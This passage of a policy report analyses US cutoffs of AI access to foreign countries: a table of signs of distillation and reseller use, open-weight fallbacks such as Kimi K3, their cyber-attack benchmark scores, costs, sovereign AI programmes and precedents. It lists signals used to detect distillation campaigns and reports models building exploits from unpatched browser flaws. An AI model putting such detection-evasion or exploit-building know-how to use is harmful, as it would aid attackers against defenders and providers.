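Limits on individual accounts will miss much of this traffic. In the campaign that Anthropic reported in June, Alibaba's 25,000 accounts averaged 1,152 exchanges each. Even if every account was active for only a month, that is 38 a day per account, fewer than the office workers in the example. Some accounts probably did much more before Anthropic banned them, but the campaign stood out mainly because many accounts behaved alike.

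The table lists signs that a regulator could ask providers for or look for itself. All of them can have innocent causes.

| Sign | What it may mean | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sales jump in nearby permitted countries soon after a cutoff | Barred users have moved to resellers or subsidiaries there | Ordinary growth, or companies that really have moved |
| New accounts reach their limits on the first day | A reseller has added them to its pool | A company has started a large project |
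| One subscription handles far more work than one person could | Several people share it | One person runs many agents |
| Many accounts send similar requests, at the same times or with the same payment cards | A distillation campaign | One company's staff use the same template |
| A group of accounts moves to a new model within a day of its release | A developer wants the newest answers to train on | Software that switches automatically |
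| Unofficial access is cheap and passes a fingerprint test | Resellers have a plentiful supply of the real model | A substitute similar enough to pass |
| Public writing or code from the barred country bears the model's habits | Ordinary use continues | Local models have learned the same habits from its answers |

A campaign that divides its requests among Anthropic, two clouds and a reseller may look unremarkable to each of them because each sees only its own share, so the US agencies recommend that providers compare records. They also advise providers to subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers to make the data less useful. If a provider wrongly suspects a permitted customer, that customer would get worse answers without being told.

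A regulator should not rely on providers alone, because they earn revenue from resellers that pay their bills. The regulator can buy unofficial access every month, record the price and test which model it gets. A rising price and more fakes would suggest that the cutoff is working. Counts of detected campaigns are harder to interpret. Anthropic's total rose from 16 million exchanges in February to nearly 200 million in September, but better detection would raise the total even if the leak stayed the same.

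Such figures mean little without a record of normal use before the cutoff. If people in a country used to have 500 million exchanges a day and now have five million through resellers, the cutoff has removed 99% of their use. At that rate, they would still have as many exchanges in less than three days as MiniMax's entire reported campaign.

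## How other countries respond, and what a cutoff costs the state that imposes it

Resellers cannot supply a whole economy, so a country that loses American models needs a substitute. For most countries that means open-weight models, the best of which come from China. Their quality largely determines how much a cutoff hurts and how easily customers can stop using American models for good.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

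Researchers usually measure the gap in months, by finding when closed models first matched today's best open-weight model. Epoch AI compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks and found an average gap of four months between January and May 2026. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 in April and judged it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The estimates probably differ partly because CAISI tested a single model, while Epoch AI followed whichever open model was best at the time.

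Under the earlier assumptions about how fast AI saves working time, a fallback four months behind the frontier would keep about five-sixths of the economic gain from AI, and the illustrative country would lose roughly 0.5% of its output. A fallback eight months behind would keep about two-thirds of the gain, and the country would lose roughly 1%.

The gap looks somewhat wider in cybersecurity. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks and a model released almost seven months earlier on a long simulated attack. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. It may have stopped narrowing since July, because Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October.

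Open models are also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a long attack run of 100 million tokens cost UK AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A user could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus, which partly offsets the DeepSeek model's weakness.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came closer to the frontier than any open-weight model before it. On Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, it ranked above the standard version of Opus 4.8 and tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Most developers in Hua's study fell back on Opus 4.8 when they lost Fable 5. But Arena's votes on single answers are a weak test of how well a model does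 long tasks.

The British and American governments ran harder tests, described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets in turning known browser flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while The Decoder reported an average of 76% for the leading American models. In a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

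These tests cover only a small part of what a model can do. UK AISI and CAISI ran a limited set because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and they based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone. A foreign hospital would get the public version of Fable 5, whose safeguards pass many security questions to an older model, but the tests left those safeguards out. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For a defender who wants to test a network, Kimi K3 may therefore be closer to Fable 5 in practice than in these scores.

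### What it takes to run such a model

Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights under its own licence, as TechInformed reported, so other organisations can run the model on their own machines. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Using only some of the weights saves computation, but the chips still have to hold all of them in memory. At one byte per weight, the weights alone would fill the memory of 20 Nvidia H200s. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot recommends linked groups of at least 64 chips.

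They also estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion, or $30,000–50,000 per chip. At that price, 64 chips cost about $2–3 million and could serve about 18,000 of the office workers in the earlier example. The 35,000 chips needed for all ten million workers would cost $1–1.75 billion. The real cost could be considerably higher, since a model as large as Kimi K3 may produce fewer tokens per chip.

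A medium-sized country can afford that, but setting it up takes time. A country that starts buying chips after a cutoff has to wait for deliveries, find electricity and hire people to run the system. In the meantime, its companies would have to rent chips, quite possibly from an American cloud provider.

### Why the fallback depends on Beijing and Washington

Chinese developers have no obligation to keep publishing their best models. Alibaba already offers some of its strongest models only as hosted services, according to Epoch AI's model data. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes open publication as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and thinks "the monetization phase has begun". If so, developers will have more reason to hold back their best work once enough customers rely on them. Beijing could also use its export law to stop publication.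 Woodward and Rogoyski cite a concern that it might do so if someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests.

The United States could make open-weight models harder to use. Soon after Kimi K3's launch, the Trump administration reportedly revived a plan to ban Chinese models. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, thought a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce because anyone can download the weights. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported in mid-October that the government had not put the models' developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. A month later, officials were considering a milder measure, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent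 runs on Alibaba's Qwen, would have to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models.

These proposals are aimed at American companies but could also affect foreigners. If Washington barred American clouds from hosting Chinese models, a Kenyan software company that rented chips from one of those clouds could lose its Chinese fallback as well as the American model. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued in a joint statement on 24 July that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. The leading closed-model developers did not sign. Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for the opposite position that week. Both sides have a financial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open model and OpenAI competes with those models.

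A country can protect itself from both governments by storing the weights and owning enough chips to run them, but its copy will fall further behind over time. If Chinese developers stopped publishing and the country could not improve the model itself, a fallback that was four months behind would be 16 months behind a year later.

### What national AI programmes buy

Many governments are already paying for their own AI, usually calling it "sovereign AI". CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counted 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Most of the projects are small, and 40% of the countries have only one. According to CNAS's index, the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment, and the ten biggest spenders for about 90%. Outside the top ten, a country's disclosed total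 rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars.

The programmes below show the range of responses. The figures for the Emirates, the EU and Britain come from Woodward and Rogoyski, and the others come from CNAS.

| Programme | Money | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, all AI investment since early 2024 | About $148 billion, at home and abroad | The Falcon open-weight models and a planned 5-gigawatt campus |
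| EU, InvestAI | €200 billion, as a target | Four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each |
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | $3.54 billion | A government cloud with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips |
| Britain, public computing | £2 billion | Twenty times as much public AI computing power by 2030 |
| 1HealthAI, Spain | $97 million | A supercomputer and support services for health research |
| University of Cape Town | About $4.2 million | Shared computing for about 300 researchers by the third year |

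The sums are hard to compare because some are planned and others already spent, and because they cover different things. At $50,000 each, the chips in Abu Dhabi's cloud would cost about $200 million, so most of its budget must be for something else.

More than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one, so about half of all projects rely on at least one American company. The Emirates had to accept American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, but Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a single frontier training cluster needs 25 to 35 times as much.

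The main obstacle to training at the frontier is its rising cost. The cost of the largest training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, a government that paid $1 billion for a competitive run this year would need $3.5 billion next year and over $12 billion the year after. Growth may be slowing, but even at the 2.4-fold annual rate measured since 2016, the third run would cost nearly $6 billion. Money alone would not buy the leading developers' experience. The Tony Blair Institute expects frontier development to stay concentrated among a few organisations.

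Matching an older model gets cheaper, however. Better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so matching the result of a $1 billion training run would cost about $125 million two years later, even before any savings from better chips. A country can therefore realistically train a useful model that is well behind the frontier. In June 2026, CNAS counted 21 projects training such models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion weights, a fortieth of Kimi K3's total. Small models can still be good at particular jobs. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Switzerland's national model, Apertus, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout.

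Running someone else's model avoids most of these costs. The developer has already paid for the training, and the government can buy chips for its most important services first and add more later. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a basic national system at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. At $40,000 per chip, $100 million would buy 2,500 chips, enough for about 700,000 office workers under the earlier assumptions. The chips would probably still be American, but they would keep working if Washington stopped selling more. Controlling inference is therefore the better investment for almost every country, although it leaves defenders without the best tools for finding unknown flaws.

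### What changed after the June 2026 order

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. The warning also applies to companies, some of which had built the suspended models into their daily work and had to stop in the middle of tasks.

There is much less evidence that anyone left American suppliers because of the order. CNAS's data end in June 2026, and the surge in national projects began before the order, so the order cannot have started it. Governments launched 51 projects in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026. Lawfare had already reported a rise from about 40 projects in 2024 to nearly 130 by January. Fear of American restrictions does seem to have contributed to the surge. In February, CNAS (2026) found that many countries were hedging against the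 possibility that Washington would "change the rules, restrict access, or use technology dependence as leverage", a worry that the order later justified.

In the best-documented responses after the order, users stayed with American companies. Most developers who lost Fable 5 switched to another Anthropic model. The European Commission used an OpenAI model while it negotiated for access to Mythos, and Britain sought access to new American models for its testers. One would expect this from customers who resent a supplier but have no equally good replacement. New data centres take years to build, so six months is too short to rule out a slower move away from American suppliers.

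Companies are using more open-weight models, but often for reasons other than fear of a cutoff. The House Homeland Security Committee found that low cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving the adoption of Chinese models in the United States. In a survey of founders backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, nearly half of the responding companies ran most of their work on open-weight models, mainly through American providers or on their own hardware, although they had little to fear from a ban on foreign users.

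The clearest official step to reduce dependence was a US presidential memorandum, issued a week before the order, that directed national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep operational control of their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that other countries take similar precautions by using two suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and keeping an open-weight fallback that staff regularly practise switching to.

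### What the sender loses

The most direct loss is revenue. The big AI providers were earning about $90 billion a year in early 2026. If, for illustration, half of that came from foreigners, cutting them all off from every model would cost $3.75 billion a month, or about $2.2 billion for a cutoff as long as the one in June. The actual June loss must have been far smaller, because the order covered only two models, one of which had few users.

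Lost trust can cost more than the interruption. If 5% of foreign customers never came back, the providers in this example would lose about $2.25 billion a year, so within a year the departures would cost as much as the cutoff. The companies and their investors would bear most of this loss, which may be one reason officials are willing to risk it. A training run costs the same however many people use the finished model, so losing foreign customers leaves less money for the next run. Woodward and Rogoyski already consider these companies fragile because they borrow so heavily.

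A state that imposes a cutoff may also lose foreign researchers. The June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees until a second letter exempted them two weeks later. A researcher who could lose access to their own work at 90 minutes' notice has a reason to take a job elsewhere. The United States was already attracting fewer foreign researchers before the order. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in 2025, and they attribute part of the problem to immigration restrictions. A cutoff would make recruitment harder, but nobody has measured by how much.

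Retaliation depends on whom Washington cuts off. China can withhold rare earths, as it did in 2025. Allies have less reason to escalate but also have strong leverage. Tech Policy Press lists Taiwan's chipmaking and access to the European market, among other examples. The EU could exclude American models from public contracts on the grounds that their supply is unreliable, and might not have to call it retaliation. An ally could also quietly do less to enforce American chip controls, which would be hard to prove and could hurt the United States more than the lost sales.

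### Encryption, GPS and Cold War controls

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that coercion drives customers away, and that repeated coercion drives them away faster. Their three precedents support this claim to very different degrees.

In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The controls failed, and Washington had dropped most of them by 2000. Researchers had published the methods, open-source programmers spread them, and American companies complained about losing sales to foreign rivals. This is a good precedent for open-weight models, which anyone can copy at almost no cost, though running Kimi K3 takes dozens of expensive chips and an encryption program runs on an ordinary computer. The precedent fits hosted models poorly because their users can copy the answers but not the model.

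GPS, the American satellite navigation system, is a closer case. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe now has its own system, Galileo, Russia has GLONASS and China has BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the three cost tens of billions of dollars in total. Russia and China would probably have wanted military systems whatever the United States did. Galileo is the more telling example because European governments had been American allies for half a century and were still not persuaded that they could rely on GPS.

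Galileo did not drive people away from GPS, and most new phones use both. But it took away much of the United States' power to threaten GPS users. That took a long time, since Galileo did not offer its first services until December 2016, almost 15 years after European governments approved it. A frontier model would be harder to duplicate, because a model matching today's best would be out of date within months, while Europe's satellites stay useful for many years.

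The Cold War controls fit the claim worst. The United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to restrict sales of advanced machines and designs to the Soviet bloc, which copied Western computers, including IBM's, but never caught up. It is hard to say how much of that was due to the controls and how much to the Soviet economy. CoCom's members were also the main alternative suppliers, so a refused buyer had few other places to go. They had agreed on the restrictions, whereas in June 2026 the United States cut off its allies without consulting them.

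The precedents suggest that a cutoff leads other governments to fund a duplicate wherever one is feasible, but ordinary users switch to it only if it is about as good or much cheaper. Open-weight models may already meet that condition for many kinds of office work, so American developers are at greater risk of losing users than GPS ever was. Chips are closer to the CoCom case as long as Huawei cannot supply many buyers and Taiwan cooperates.

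### When delay is worth the price

Supporters of restrictions can accept all this and still argue that a temporary lead is valuable. Woodward and Rogoyski, who worry about cutoffs, concede that even a restriction that eventually fails "fails slowly", and that losing access to the frontier for months or years does real harm. A state that cuts off a military rival intends that harm.

The value of a lead depends on the speed of progress. If the length of cyber tasks AI can do keeps doubling every 4.7 months, as in AISI's trend, a lead of six or seven months lets a model do tasks 2.4 to 2.8 times as long. If doubling took two years, the same lead would make the tasks only about 20% longer, which would justify hardly any sacrifice.

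Open-weight models limit how long a cutoff of hosted models can delay a rival. A rival that loses access to a new American model can get similar abilities from an open one about four months later, or six to seven months later for cyber work. Stopping distillation might lengthen the gap, but a cutoff that persuaded more governments and companies to invest in open models could shorten it. A lasting cutoff would keep the rival that far behind, but the cost to the state imposing it would continue too. In the revenue example, that cost is $3.75 billion a month if the cutoff covers all foreigners, and $150 million a month if it covers only a country with 2% of the market. A few months' lead over a dangerous rival could easily justify the smaller cost.

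The state imposing a cutoff also has to use the time before open models catch up. UK AISI describes this gap as a chance for defenders with the best closed models to prepare before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. That preparation has to include getting security fixes to users quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could use public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks for about $1,000 each. A cutoff that also excludes defenders in allied countries wastes much of the delay, because those countries' hospitals and power companies will be no better prepared when open models catch up.
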